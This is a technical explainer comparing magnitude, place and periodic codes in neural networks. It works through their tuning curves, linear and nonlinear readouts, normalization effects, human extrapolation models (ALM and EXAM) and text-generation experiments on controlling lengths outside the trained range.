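# How magnitude codes and place codes behave beyond the trained range in neural networks

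## What are magnitude codes and place codes, and what does extrapolation mean here?

A neural network computes with lists of numbers, the activities of its units. In many tasks these activities must represent a quantity, such as the length of a line of text, the position of a word in a sentence or the number of objects in a picture. A code is the rule that links the quantity to the activities. Two codes may work equally well on familiar values but behave differently on a value larger than any in the training data. Extrapolation means behaving correctly on such larger values, and is usually harder than interpolation, which means behaving correctly on values that lie between trained ones.

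Most of what follows uses the example of a network trained on lengths from 1 to 20 and then given a length of 30. The interval from 1 to 20 is the trained range.

### Length 30 in three codes

A magnitude code represents length as distance along one direction. In its simplest form the vector of activities for length $n$ is

$$h(n) = b + n\,v,$$

with a fixed starting point $b$ and a fixed direction $v$. The tuning curve of a unit, which is the graph of its activity against the quantity, is then a straight ramp that rises or falls. Length 30 lies on the same line as the trained lengths, half as far again from the start as length 20.

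In practice, the activity in a magnitude code often rises along a curve rather than a straight line. Chen and Verguts (2013), in *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, simulated number-sensitive neurons with the curve $a \log n + b$ plus noise. On that curve, going from 20 to 30 adds 58 percent as much activity as going from 10 to 20. Activity still increases with $n$, but a linear readout will underestimate larger numbers.

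In a place code each unit responds only near its own preferred value, so the identity of the active units shows the length. A common formula for the unit with preferred value $c_i$ is

$$h_i(n) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(n-c_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the width. The tuning curve is a bump. Suppose the network has twenty units with preferred values 1 to 20 and a width of 2. At length 30 the nearest unit, the one for 20, reaches about four millionths of its peak, and the rest are quieter still. Adding a unit for 30 in advance would not help much: it would fire at full strength, but it was silent throughout training, so no example has shaped the weights that lead out of it. In the narrowest version, a one-hot code, exactly one unit is active for each value.

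Bumps can also widen as values grow. Dehaene (2007) models number detectors whose tuning is Gaussian on the logarithm of the number. With a width of 0.25 on the natural-log scale, the unit tuned to 20 would still respond to 30 at 27 percent of its peak. Such a code fades gradually past the trained range, but no training example produced the faint pattern that remains.

A periodic code uses sines and cosines of the quantity:

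$$h(n) = \left(\sin\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right).$$

The tuning curve is a wave, and the pair of values works like the hand of a clock that goes round once every $T$ steps. With a period of 10, length 30 gives the same state as 10 and 20. A second pair with a period of 7 distinguishes the three lengths, because 10, 20 and 30 leave remainders of 3, 6 and 2 when divided by 7. At length 30, each pair is then in a state that training covered, but the combination of states is new.

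| Code | Length 10 | Length 20 | Length 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude: distance along $v$ | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Place: most active unit and its activity | unit 10, at 1 | unit 20, at 1 | unit 20, at 0.000004 |
| Periodic, period 10: steps into the cycle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Periodic, period 7: steps into the cycle | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The codes are less distinct than they look from their formulas. A sine wave with a period of many thousands is almost straight between 1 and 30, so it behaves as a ramp over that range.

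### Where the distinction comes from

The contrast between magnitude and place codes comes from research on how animals and people represent number. *A Computational Model of Number Comparison* (Zorzi and Butterworth, 1999) compares the two. Its own model uses a magnitude code, in which the count of active units equals the number represented and the units for a smaller number are always a subset of those for a larger one, so 8 and 9 share eight active units, and 1 and 2 share one. An earlier model of multiplication uses a place code, in which the number 5 activates a unit for 5 and, more weakly, the units for its neighbours 4 and 6. In this code, 4 and 8 have no active units in common, and the pattern itself does not show which is larger.

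The first scheme is called a thermometer code. *Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation* (2023) defines it as follows: for a level $s$, unit $i$ takes the value $+1$ if $i \le s$ and $-1$ otherwise. This is a magnitude code because the sum over all units rises steadily with the level, although each unit's tuning curve is a step rather than a ramp. With $D$ units, the code can represent only $D+1$ levels, including zero, so a thermometer of twenty units is in the same state for 30 as for 20. A thermometer of thirty units can represent 30, but if training stopped at 20, units 21 to 30 never switched on during training, and the code then has the same problem as a place code.

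Researchers have recorded both kinds of unit in brains. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, showed monkeys arrays of 2 to 32 dots and recorded from 57 parietal neurons. Firing rose significantly with the number of dots in 14 of them and fell in 17. A recent study of pigeons, *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, found 191 number-sensitive neurons. Firing mostly rose with number in 155 of them and mostly fell in 36. Tuned neurons are just as well documented. Nieder (2017), in *Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex*, describes a monkey prefrontal neuron that responded most to six items when tested with 1 to 30. According to *Population coding for visual and auditory quantity in human numerotopic maps*, single neurons in human patients responded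 most to one number between one and five, and less the further a display was from that number.

Researchers have not settled why a brain would use both codes. Nieder thinks the most likely reason is that they suit different tasks. Judging which of two quantities is larger favours ramping units, and matching an exact quantity favours tuned units. He adds that nobody had yet tested this by training monkeys on both tasks with the same magnitudes. The codes can also be successive stages of one computation. In two of the models that Roitman and colleagues review, units that ramp with the total feed units that each respond to a particular number.

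The brain has examples of each code in the cells that track an animal's position and movement. Place cells, in the hippocampus, fire when the animal is at one location, which is a place code. Grid cells fire at the points of a regular triangular lattice that covers every environment the animal visits, which is a periodic code in two dimensions (Bush, Barry and Burgess, 2014, *What do grid cells contribute to place cell firing?*). Speed cells fire in proportion to running speed, which is a magnitude code. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* (Dickmann, Korte and colleagues, 2026) surveys all three cell types.

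Zhang, Hendrikx and colleagues (2025) point out in *Numerosity adaptation suppresses early visual responses* that a unit that prefers the largest value tested looks much like a unit that ramps. Chen and Verguts simulated only ramping neurons, half rising and half falling, tested them on the numbers 1 to 5, and sorted them by the number that drew the largest response. Without noise, half would seem to prefer 1 and half 5, but with noise a fair share appeared to be tuned to 2, 3 or 4. In the running example, a unit whose activity climbs all the way from 1 to 20 may be a ramp, or it may be one side of a bump centred on 20 or 25. Lengths inside the trained range can leave the two hard to separate, but a test at 30 or 40 would distinguish them.

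### Input, internal state and output

"Outside the trained range" can describe the value that enters the network, the internal state that value produces, or the answer the network has to give. Often only some of these are outside the range covered in training.

Shultz, Nobandegani and Wang (2022), in *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization*, trained small networks to pick the larger of two numbers. Each input unit's activity equals the number it represents, which is the simplest kind of magnitude code. After training on pairs of digits from 1 to 9, the networks chose correctly for 97 percent of two-digit pairs, 96 percent of three-digit pairs and 93 percent of four-digit pairs. These inputs lay far outside the trained range, but the only possible answers were still "left" and "right", as in training.

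Even so, the internal state matters. In one representative network, the left output weighted the left number by 1.4 and the right number by −1.22, while the right output weighted the right number by 0.97 and the left number by −1. These weights cancel well enough for digits, but for the pair 1234 and 1235 they give about +221 on the left and −36 on the right, ignoring the small constant terms, so the network picks the wrong side.

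Familiar inputs can also require a new output. Suppose a network has learned to add lengths whose totals never exceeded 20, and it then receives 15 and 15. Both inputs are familiar, but the total it must represent and the answer it must produce are new. If its output layer has one unit for each answer from 1 to 20, it can't give the right answer whatever internal code it uses, because it has no unit for 30. A language model has a milder version of this problem. Its vocabulary may well contain a token for "30", but that token may never have been the right answer to this kind of question in training.

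An input can also be outside the trained range while the part of the internal state that matters stays within it. If a computation depends only on the distance between two tokens, then tokens 28 and 30 give it a distance of 2, which was common in training. Similarly, each pair in the periodic code can stay within its trained range when the input does not. The readout is whatever later computation takes the quantity from the code, and whether an internal state counts as new therefore depends on which part of the state the readout uses.

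A network can generalize to new objects without extrapolating to new quantities. Thompson, Sheahan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model*, trained a network to count one to five letters in an image and tested it on letters absent from training. It reached 98.1 percent accuracy, against 72.1 percent for a standard image network. The test numbers were still one to five, and the one-hot output had no unit for six.

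### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each token as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer applies a linear projection to this sum, computes something from the result, and adds its output back. After the last layer, a linear map turns the sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the prediction of the next token. A length code in a transformer is a pattern somewhere in the residual stream.

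Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a query vector $q_i$ at the current token and a key vector $k_j$ at each token it can draw on. Their dot product is the attention score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}.$$

Practical versions also divide the scores by a constant. The head then adds up information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Because the weights always total one, more weight on one token leaves less for the others. If all scores are equal, each token gets a weight of 0.05 when there are 20 tokens and 0.033 when there are 30.

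Most transformers normalize a layer's input vector, rescaling it to a standard size before the layer uses it. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their mathematics because it can be merged into the neighbouring weights, except for a scale factor that varies from vector to vector. That factor matters for a magnitude code, because normalization would erase a length that only made the whole vector longer. A length survives only in proportion to the rest of the vector.

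Attention on its own ignores order, so shuffling the tokens that a head can attend to leaves the weighted sum unchanged. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, therefore notes that a model without recurrence or convolution needs some added information about position. Language models usually let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and this restriction alone can produce some internal representation of position. *ExPe* (2025) reports that explicit position information still improves performance significantly.

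The original transformer added a periodic code to each token vector, using sines and cosines with periods from about six positions to tens of thousands. Moving $k$ positions along rotates each sine-cosine pair by the same angle from any starting point. The designers hoped that this would make relative position easy to learn and might let the model handle longer sequences than those in training. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) call this ability extrapolation in *Train Short, Test Long*. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) lists extrapolation as a theoretical advantage of the sinusoids, whereas *ExPe* describes the failure to extrapolate as one of their faults.

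The usual alternative is a learned position table, a matrix with one trained vector for each position up to a maximum. Looking up a row is equivalent to multiplying the matrix by a one-hot place code. A table with 20 rows has no vector for position 30, and a row added after training holds untrained numbers.

### What a linear probe can show

To find out how a network represents a quantity, researchers often fit a linear probe, a linear model that predicts the quantity from the network's internal activations. A good fit shows that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the quantity over the range of the data. It does not show that the network uses that sum, or that the code is a magnitude code. For example, a probe on the one-hot place code for lengths 1 to 20 can give the unit for 1 a weight of 1, the unit for 2 a weight of 2, and so on. This probe is exactly right for every trained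 length, although no unit's activation rises steadily with length.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same thing in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. A probe fitted to the model's activations explained 98.5 percent of the variance in the number of characters in the current line of text. But the count lay along a curve that twists through about six dimensions, and each feature the researchers found along it responded to a limited range of counts, much as place cells do. Showing that the model uses the count required an intervention. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that carried the count with its average for a different count, the model changed its prediction of where the line would break.

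## Why should a linear readout extend on a magnitude code and fail on a place code?

Within the trained range, a linear readout can recover length from a magnitude code or from a place code. It multiplies each activity by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias:

$$\hat y(n) = w\cdot h(n) + a.$$

Training on lengths 1 to 20 sets the weights $w$ and the bias $a$. The readout's output at length 30 then depends on the code $h(n)$ at $n = 30$.

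### A line continues past the last training point

For the magnitude code $h(n) = b + n\,v$, the readout becomes

$$\hat y(n) = (w\cdot v)\,n + (w\cdot b + a),$$

which is a straight line in $n$. Two points fix a line, so a readout that gives 10 at length 10 and 20 at length 20 also gives 30 at length 30 and 1,000 at length 1,000. It needs no training example at 30, because the same weights do the work at every length.

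Noise in the training data makes the fitted slope slightly wrong, and a wrong slope matters more further out. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a page from a statistics course, gives the standard formula. If the true relation is a line and each of $N$ training targets carries independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the fitted value at $x$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}[\hat y(x)] = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{N} + \frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\right),$$

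where $\bar x$ is the mean of the training values. The $1/N$ term reflects uncertainty about the height of the line, and the other term reflects uncertainty about its slope. With one example at each length from 1 to 20, the mean is 10.5 and the sum in the denominator is 665. The standard error is then $0.22\sigma$ at the mean, $0.43\sigma$ at length 20, $0.79\sigma$ at length 30 and $3.5\sigma$ at length 100. Far from the data it grows in proportion to the distance. A single new observation has noise of its own, which adds another $\sigma^2$ to the variance.

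More data reduces this error only if the code is straight. If the code curves, a linear readout makes a systematic error that more data from the trained range can't remove. In the logarithmic code that Chen and Verguts simulated, each doubling adds the same amount of activity. A linear readout fitted at 10 and 20 therefore decodes 40 as 30 and 80 as 40.

### A place code leaves the readout with its bias

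Now take ten of the Gaussian units described earlier, centred at 2, 4, and so on up to 20, each with a width of 2. The readout is

$$\hat y(n) = a + \sum_i w_i\,h_i(n).$$

The last unit's activity falls quickly past the edge of the range, to 61 percent of its peak at length 22, 14 percent at 24 and 1 percent at 26. At length 30 it is $\exp(-12.5)$, about four millionths, so the weighted sum is almost zero and the readout outputs almost exactly its bias. That output is 0 if training left the bias at 0, or 10.5 if the bias is the average training length.

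The trained weights may well rise steadily from the unit for 2 to the unit for 20, but this trend doesn't help with an input of 30, because the units have almost no activity for the weights to multiply. The unit for 20 would need a weight of about 8 million to produce a reading of 30, and that weight would make every reading near 20 far too large.

Some readouts divide by the total activity, so that they take an average of the preferred values:

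$$\hat y(n) = \frac{\sum_i c_i\,h_i(n)}{\sum_i h_i(n)}.$$

This avoids the collapse to the bias, but the readout gets stuck at the last preferred value, 20. At length 30, the unit for 20 is only weakly active, but it is still about 245 times as active as the unit for 18, so the average is 19.99. At length 100 the average is 20, so the output is almost the same for both lengths.

Dividing each place-code activity, $\exp(-(n-c_i)^2/8)$, by the sum of all the activities cancels the $n^2$ term and leaves a softmax over the scores $n c_i/4 - c_i^2/8$. Each score is a straight line in $n$, so a softmax can turn a magnitude code into a place code. Past the trained range, the unit with the steepest score gets nearly all the weight, however large $n$ becomes.

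As noted earlier, a unit for 30 added in advance would stay untrained. How much training a new unit gets depends on its distance from the trained range. For a squared-error loss $L = \tfrac12\sum_n(\hat y(n)-y(n))^2$, the gradient on a unit's weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \sum_n \big(\hat y(n)-y(n)\big)\,h_i(n).$$

For a unit centred at 30, $h_i(n)$ is almost zero throughout training, so its weight stays close to its random starting value. A unit centred at 22 reaches 61 percent of its peak at length 20, so training does change its weight, but only to improve the readings at 18, 19 and 20. The width of the bumps therefore limits how far past length 20 training has any effect, and even within that distance the readout may still be wrong.

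### A periodic code keeps its range, and its rotations

A linear readout of one sine-cosine pair is itself a wave:

$$w_1\sin\frac{2\pi n}{T} + w_2\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T} + a = A\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi n}{T}+\varphi\right) + a, \qquad A=\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}.$$

A linear readout of one sine-cosine pair with period $T$ always stays between $a-A$ and $a+A$, where $a$ is its offset and $A$ its amplitude, and it gives the same output for $n$ and $n+T$. Adding more pairs widens this interval and delays the repeat, but the output stays bounded. For example, with a period of 40, the readout $10 - 10\cos(2\pi n/40)$ is within about 2 of $n$ between 0 and 20. Beyond 20 it decreases, giving 10 at $n=30$ and 0 at $n=40$.

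Although it can't continue a line, a periodic code carries over another operation perfectly. Write $\theta = 2\pi n/T$ for the angle at length $n$ and $\alpha = 2\pi k/T$ for the angle that corresponds to $k$ steps. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix}\sin(\theta+\alpha)\\ \cos(\theta+\alpha)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\alpha & \sin\alpha\\ -\sin\alpha & \cos\alpha\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\sin\theta\\ \cos\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

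The matrix depends on $k$ but not on $n$. If a network learns the matrix for "add 3" from lengths 1 to 17, the same matrix takes 30 to 33. With periods of 10 and 7, it moves the two clocks from 0 and 2 to 3 and 5, the remainders of 33. Comparison works similarly because the dot product of the pairs for $m$ and $n$ is $\cos(2\pi(m-n)/T)$, which depends only on the difference. Rotary encoding, a common way to represent position in language models, relies on this.

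In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding result for adding two variable numbers. If each pair is written as one complex number, multiplying the codes for two numbers component by component gives the code for their sum, without carrying digits. They also show that multiplication can't be done component by component. To find even one component of the code for $xy$, a network must combine several components from each input, because many different inputs share the same value of any single component. A periodic code therefore helps much more with shifting, adding or comparing lengths outside the trained range than with multiplying them. The network also needs a nonlinear step to output an ordinary number, such as finding the digit whose code best matches each pair.

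### Normalization can bend a magnitude code

The magnitude derivation assumed that the readout receives the code unchanged. In a transformer, a normalization step usually comes first. Suppose the activations consist of a length $x$ along one direction and an unrelated component of size 20 at right angles to it. The whole vector then has size $\sqrt{x^2+400}$. If normalization rescales the vector to size one, the part left along the length direction is

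$$s(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2+400}}.$$

The value of $s(x)$ is 0.447 at length 10, 0.707 at length 20 and 0.894 at length 40. A line fitted to the values at lengths 10 and 20 gives an estimate of about 27 for length 40. Because $s(x)$ cannot exceed 1, the estimate never goes above 31.3.

The table shows the output of each readout, set using lengths up to 20. For the logarithmic and normalized codes, the readout is a line fitted at lengths 10 and 20.

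| Code and readout | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, straight | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Magnitude, logarithmic | 20 | 25.8 | 30 | 43.2 |
| Magnitude, after normalization | 20 | 24.8 | 27.2 | 30.5 |
| Place, plain readout | about 20 | the bias | the bias | the bias |
| Place, average of preferred values | 19.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Periodic, one pair with period 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

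After normalization, the ratio between the two components in this example is still $x/20$, so a later computation can recover $x$ exactly by dividing one by the other. In practice, the differences in $s$ become very small as length grows. One extra step changes $s$ about 95 times less at length 100 than at length 10. If the other component is 200 instead of 20, the curve is nearly straight over this range, and the same fitting procedure gives 39.5 for a length of 40. However, length then makes up only a small part of the vector.

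*xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023) builds a magnitude code into a language model, but normalization limits the code's range. Every number in the text becomes the same token, and the model multiplies that token's vector by the number's value. The model then adds a position vector and applies layer norm, which subtracts the mean and rescales the result to a fixed size. If the token's vector and the position vector have length one and are at right angles, this turns the value $x$ into $x/\sqrt{1+x^2}$, which levels off as $x$ grows. Golkar and colleagues therefore rescaled all the numbers in their data to lie between −5 and 5. Kreitner and colleagues object that this leaves the method with a very limited range and precision. Periodic codes avoid the problem because $\sin^2\theta+\cos^2\theta=1$ for every number, so the vector's size stays constant.

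One remedy is to use several scales at once. In a revised version, Golkar and colleagues give the model several number vectors with strengths $\tanh(10^i x)$, each with a different $i$, so that each vector is most sensitive to a different order of magnitude. Even the slowest of these curves eventually flattens. In tests on simulated planetary orbits, the models had to estimate a simulation's time step when the true value fell in a gap between trained values. The mean squared error rose from 0.00125 with one number vector to above 0.003 with more. These tests measured interpolation, so they don't show what several scales do beyond the largest trained value.

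Lin, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *NuTime*, derive a similar curve for a number $x$ that passes through a linear layer and then layer norm. With weight vector $\mathbf w$, bias vector $\mathbf b$ and an adjustable multiplier $k$ on the bias, the output is

$$\mathbf y = \frac{x\,\mathbf w + k\,\mathbf b}{\sqrt{x^2\sigma_w^2 + k^2\sigma_b^2}},$$

where $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_b$ measure the spread of the two vectors' entries. Here the bias plays the part of the unrelated component. When $x$ is much larger than $k$, the output settles at a constant that shows only the sign of $x$. When $x$ is much smaller than $k$, the output is almost pure bias. Their model for time series therefore runs copies of the layer with $k$ from 0.0001 to 10,000 and gives more weight to the copies whose scale is close to $x$.

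### What a nonlinear readout does outside the data

Most networks read a code through at least one hidden layer. A common choice is the ReLU unit, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove that such networks become linear outside their training data. Start at the origin, move a distance $t$ in some direction $v$, then go a further distance $h$. For a network $f$, there is a constant slope $\beta_v$ such that

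$$\left|\frac{f\big((t+h)v\big)-f(tv)}{h}-\beta_v\right| < \epsilon$$

once $t$ is of the order of $1/\epsilon$. The slope depends on the training data and on the direction.

Along a ray from the origin, a ReLU unit switches on or off at most once. Far enough out, no unit switches again, and the output is a sum of straight lines. This argument doesn't establish how far out the last switch comes. The theorem adds a rate, but only for a two-layer network trained with squared loss in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights with a particular scaling, and learns by infinitesimally small steps. Xu and colleagues also trained finite networks of various depths and widths. Just outside the training data, a straight line explained more than 99 percent of the variance in the networks' predictions along each direction.

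A straight continuation is correct only if the target is straight too. Suppose a ReLU network learns to output $n^2$ for lengths up to 20 and then continues at its slope there, about 40 per step. It gives 800 instead of 900 at length 30, and 1,200 instead of 1,600 at length 40. In the experiments, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable training settings, they extrapolated the sum of absolute values, which bends at zero but is straight along every ray from the origin.

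Even when the target is linear, a network isn't guaranteed to extrapolate correctly. A second theorem shows that the network converges to the right linear function as the number of examples grows, if the training data cover every direction from the origin in one connected region. When the experimenters held one input fixed or restricted some inputs to one sign, errors outside the data were much larger. The running example doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because lengths are never negative. The first theorem still implies that the output will follow a line, but the second doesn't guarantee the right slope.

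Networks with other activation functions extrapolate different functions. Networks with tanh units extrapolated a tanh target when the training range was wide enough, but they did not extrapolate other functions. Two-layer networks with squaring units extrapolated quadratics, but four-layer ones did not, because stacking the layers produces higher powers. Xu and colleagues propose that networks extrapolate well on nonlinear tasks when the designer has built the right nonlinearity into the architecture or the inputs. When the target is $n^2$, for example, a network that receives $n^2$ as an input only has to learn a straight line.

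None of this makes a place code work beyond the trained range. With a magnitude code, going from 20 to 30 moves the activations further along a line, which is the situation in the theorem. With the Gaussian units above, every activity shrinks to almost zero, so the activations move towards the origin. Any continuous readout, however many layers it has, must then give nearly the same output as it gives for a vector of zeros. If the code is normalized first, the output stays close to the one associated with the unit for 20. The next section describes an experiment that tests such predictions by training networks to return the number they receive.

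Layer norm also changes how the hidden layers behave. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer norm anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully trained network keeps its expected output within a fixed bound for all inputs. Without layer norm, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. The researchers also trained small ReLU networks on points from a straight line. The plain network continued the line beyond the data, while the networks with a layer norm soon levelled off. The bound depends on how training chooses the weights, because a network with layer norm and hand-set weights can fit the same data and still have an output that grows without limit.

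Levelling off causes errors when the true relation keeps rising, as it does for length, but it can help in other tasks. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on small proteins and tested them on larger ones. On the larger proteins, the networks with layer norm explained 50 percent of the variance in a structural measure, compared with 31 percent for the plain network. On small proteins the two were almost equal, at 60 and 58 percent. The plain network did worse on large proteins partly because it made more extreme predictions.

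### ALM, EXAM and how people extrapolate

Psychologists examined the same contrast in the 1990s. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, studied how people learn the relation between two quantities. In their main experiment, 108 students saw a bar whose length stood for an amount of a substance and set a second bar to predict the arousal it would cause. The first bar could run from 0 to 100, but all 200 training trials used values between 30 and 70. Each student learned a linear, an exponential or a quadratic relation from feedback. The students then made 45 predictions without feedback, 15 inside the trained range, 15 below and 15 above.

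Inside the trained range, the students were accurate, with an average error of 3.2 on a response scale of 250. Outside it, their responses went far beyond any they had learned and roughly followed the shape of the true function. Their answers there were systematically too low for the linear function, on both sides of the trained range, and too high for the exponential and quadratic functions.

The researchers compared these results with the associative-learning model (ALM), which uses a place code. It has 201 input units, one for every half step from 0 to 100, and 251 output units, one for every possible response. Each input unit responds most strongly to its preferred value, and its response falls off as a Gaussian on either side. Training strengthens the links between the active inputs and the correct outputs. The model's answer is the average of the output values, weighted by activity.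 Units for stimuli above 70 exist from the start, but training barely changes their links.

ALM learned the trained values well and interpolated between them, but its answers barely left the range of trained responses. For the linear function, $y = 2.2x + 30$, that range was 96 to 184, while the correct answer at $x = 100$ is 250. DeLosh and colleagues varied the parameter that sets the width of the bumps over a thousandfold range, and no value gave substantial extrapolation.

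Their alternative, the extrapolation-association model (EXAM), learns in the same way but constructs its answer differently. It finds the trained stimulus $X_i$ closest to the new stimulus $X$, recalls the responses $m$ that belong to $X_i$ and its neighbours, and continues along the slope between them:

$$\hat Y = m(X_i) + \frac{m(X_{i+1})-m(X_{i-1})}{X_{i+1}-X_{i-1}}\,(X-X_i).$$

At the end of the trained range, where one neighbour is missing, the model uses $X_i$ in its place. In the running example, suppose the last two stored lengths are 18 and 20 and the model has learned to return them unchanged. The slope is then 1, so the answer at length 30 is $20 + 1\times 10 = 30$. The place code supplies the stored points, but the extrapolation comes from the factor $X - X_i$, in which the new stimulus enters as a magnitude.

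EXAM fitted the students' answers better than ALM did, and better than two models that fit a single formula to all the data. One of those two learned and continued the linear function perfectly, which the students did not do. EXAM can produce the students' low answers because ALM's learning rule trains stimuli at the edges of the range more slowly, since these have neighbours on only one side. That explanation requires slow learning and wide bumps, and EXAM still fitted the linear function less well below the trained range. In later experiments, some people learned to continue a sine wave, which EXAM could not reproduce with its straight-line rule.

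Individual students differed in ways the averages don't show. Of the 36 who learned the quadratic function, 29 extrapolated on both sides of the trained range, 5 only on the low side, and 2 not at all. Those two kept giving responses they had learned in training, much as ALM does. In *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues later found the same split between learners who store examples and learners who work out the rule, and linked it to working memory capacity. This behaviour doesn't show which code a person's neurons use, since a place code with EXAM's rule added also extrapolates. It does show that a test inside the trained range can reveal little about extrapolation, because in the study by DeLosh and colleagues the students who extrapolated and those who did not looked alike on every value between 30 and 70.

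## What happens when the same network is given each kind of code?

Psychologists can only infer from behaviour which code a student might be using, but an experimenter can choose the code for an artificial network and keep everything else the same. Several groups have compared codes this way on values outside the trained range. Feeding in the number itself often works best, but it doesn't work in every network or for every task.

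### Text generators and unseen lengths

By 2021, researchers usually controlled the length of generated text by supplying the desired length as an extra input. Some used a separately trained vector for each length and others used sinusoids. In *An Empirical Study of Extrapolation in Text Generation with Scalar Control*, Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) asked which inputs would still work for lengths missing from training.

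The comparison covers four ways to encode length. A learned embedding has one trained vector per length, so it is a place code, like a learned position table. The sinusoidal input is a periodic code. The scalar input is the number itself, a magnitude code on a single unit. The repeated scalar copies that number into many units. Each copy has different random starting weights, so training has several chances of a useful start.

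In the main experiment, the generator was trained on English sentences of up to 20 tokens and then asked for texts of 21 to 30 tokens. It was either a transformer or an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one token to the next. At each step it received the previous token, the desired length and the length so far. Accuracy is the share of texts with exactly the requested length.

| Code for length | LSTM accuracy | LSTM squared error | Transformer accuracy | Transformer squared error |
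|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned embedding | 10.0% | 196.3 | 11.1% | 175.8 |
| Sinusoidal | 8.9% | 39.9 | 13.3% | 72.0 |
| Scalar | 93.3% | 0.1 | 62.2% | 0.5 |
| Repeated scalar | 100.0% | 0.0 | 7.8% | 33.9 |

The sinusoidal LSTM did about as badly as a generator that always stopped at 20, which would have a squared error of 38.5 over these targets. Learned embeddings did much worse, with a typical error of 13 or 14 tokens, as expected from vectors that still hold their random starting values. All the percentages are consistent with a test of only 90 texts, so the differences among the poor results may reflect only a few sentences. The gap between 10 and 93 percent is far too large to explain that way.

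Within the trained range, the transformer did about equally well with all three codes. It hit the requested length 82 percent of the time with learned embeddings, 80 percent with sinusoids and 81 percent with the scalar. The LSTM did much better with the scalar, at 95.5 percent, than with learned embeddings, at 52.5 percent, or sinusoids, at 43 percent.

Producing lengths below the trained range was harder. After training on lengths from 7 to 30, the LSTM produced the right length below 7 in 15 percent of cases with the single scalar, 55 percent with the repeated scalar, and none with the other two codes. The transformer with the single scalar also never produced the right length.

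A second task controlled how far a paraphrase departed from the original sentence, on a scale from 0 to 10 based on the words the two shared. Training covered values up to 7. For larger values, the LSTM's squared error was 23.6 with learned embeddings, about 12 with sinusoids, 7.1 with the single scalar and 4.6 with the repeated scalar. In the transformer, the single scalar did not help (21.7, against 21.4 for learned embeddings), but the repeated scalar reduced the error to 10.1.

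The third task was to generate one-star restaurant reviews after training on reviews with two to five stars. A separate classifier, right about 65 percent of the time, scored the results. The LSTM succeeded in 1 percent of cases with learned embeddings, 37 percent with sinusoids, 20 percent with the scalar and 35 percent with the repeated scalar. The two scalar inputs had the smallest squared errors, so their misses were closer to the target. The code is only part of the difficulty in this task, because a very negative review may need words that milder reviews don't contain.

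### Why repeating the number hurts the transformer

The LSTM got a perfect score with the repeated scalar, but the transformer got 7.8 percent. The repeated scalar was also the transformer's worst code inside the trained range, at 49.5 percent. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick don't explain this result, but normalization could be the cause.

In the earlier normalization example, with an unrelated component of size 20, a single copy of the length $x$ makes up 0.707 of the vector at length 20 and 0.832 at length 30. With 16 copies, the length component has size $4x$, and these values become 0.970 and 0.986. The increase between lengths 20 and 30 is now about eight times smaller, and the length component dominates the vector.

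If this is right, repeating the number should help when values are small and hurt when they are large. The results fit this prediction. In the transformer, the repeated scalar beat the single one on the paraphrase scale, which stops at 10, and on lengths below 7, where it cut the squared error from 18.8 to 3.2. This explanation is an inference, and dividing all the lengths by 30 before training would be a simple way to test it.

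The single scalar isn't reliable in a transformer either. On a second dataset, of Quora questions, a transformer given the scalar produced the right length for 1.1 percent of targets between 21 and 30, compared with 94.9 percent for the LSTM. Even on trained lengths, the transformer was right only 14.7 percent of the time, so extrapolation can't explain all of the errors.

### The remaining length may never leave the trained range

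The generators also received the length so far, which may have made the task much easier than it looks. To stop at the right place, a network needs only the difference between the desired length $L$ and the current length $t$. With scalar inputs, one positive and one negative weight of equal size compute it:

$$w L - w t = w(L-t).$$

For a target of 30, this difference falls to 20 after ten tokens. From then on it takes only values that were common in training, and it reaches zero when the LSTM should stop. The LSTM may therefore have stopped correctly at 30 without relying on any difference it hadn't seen in training.

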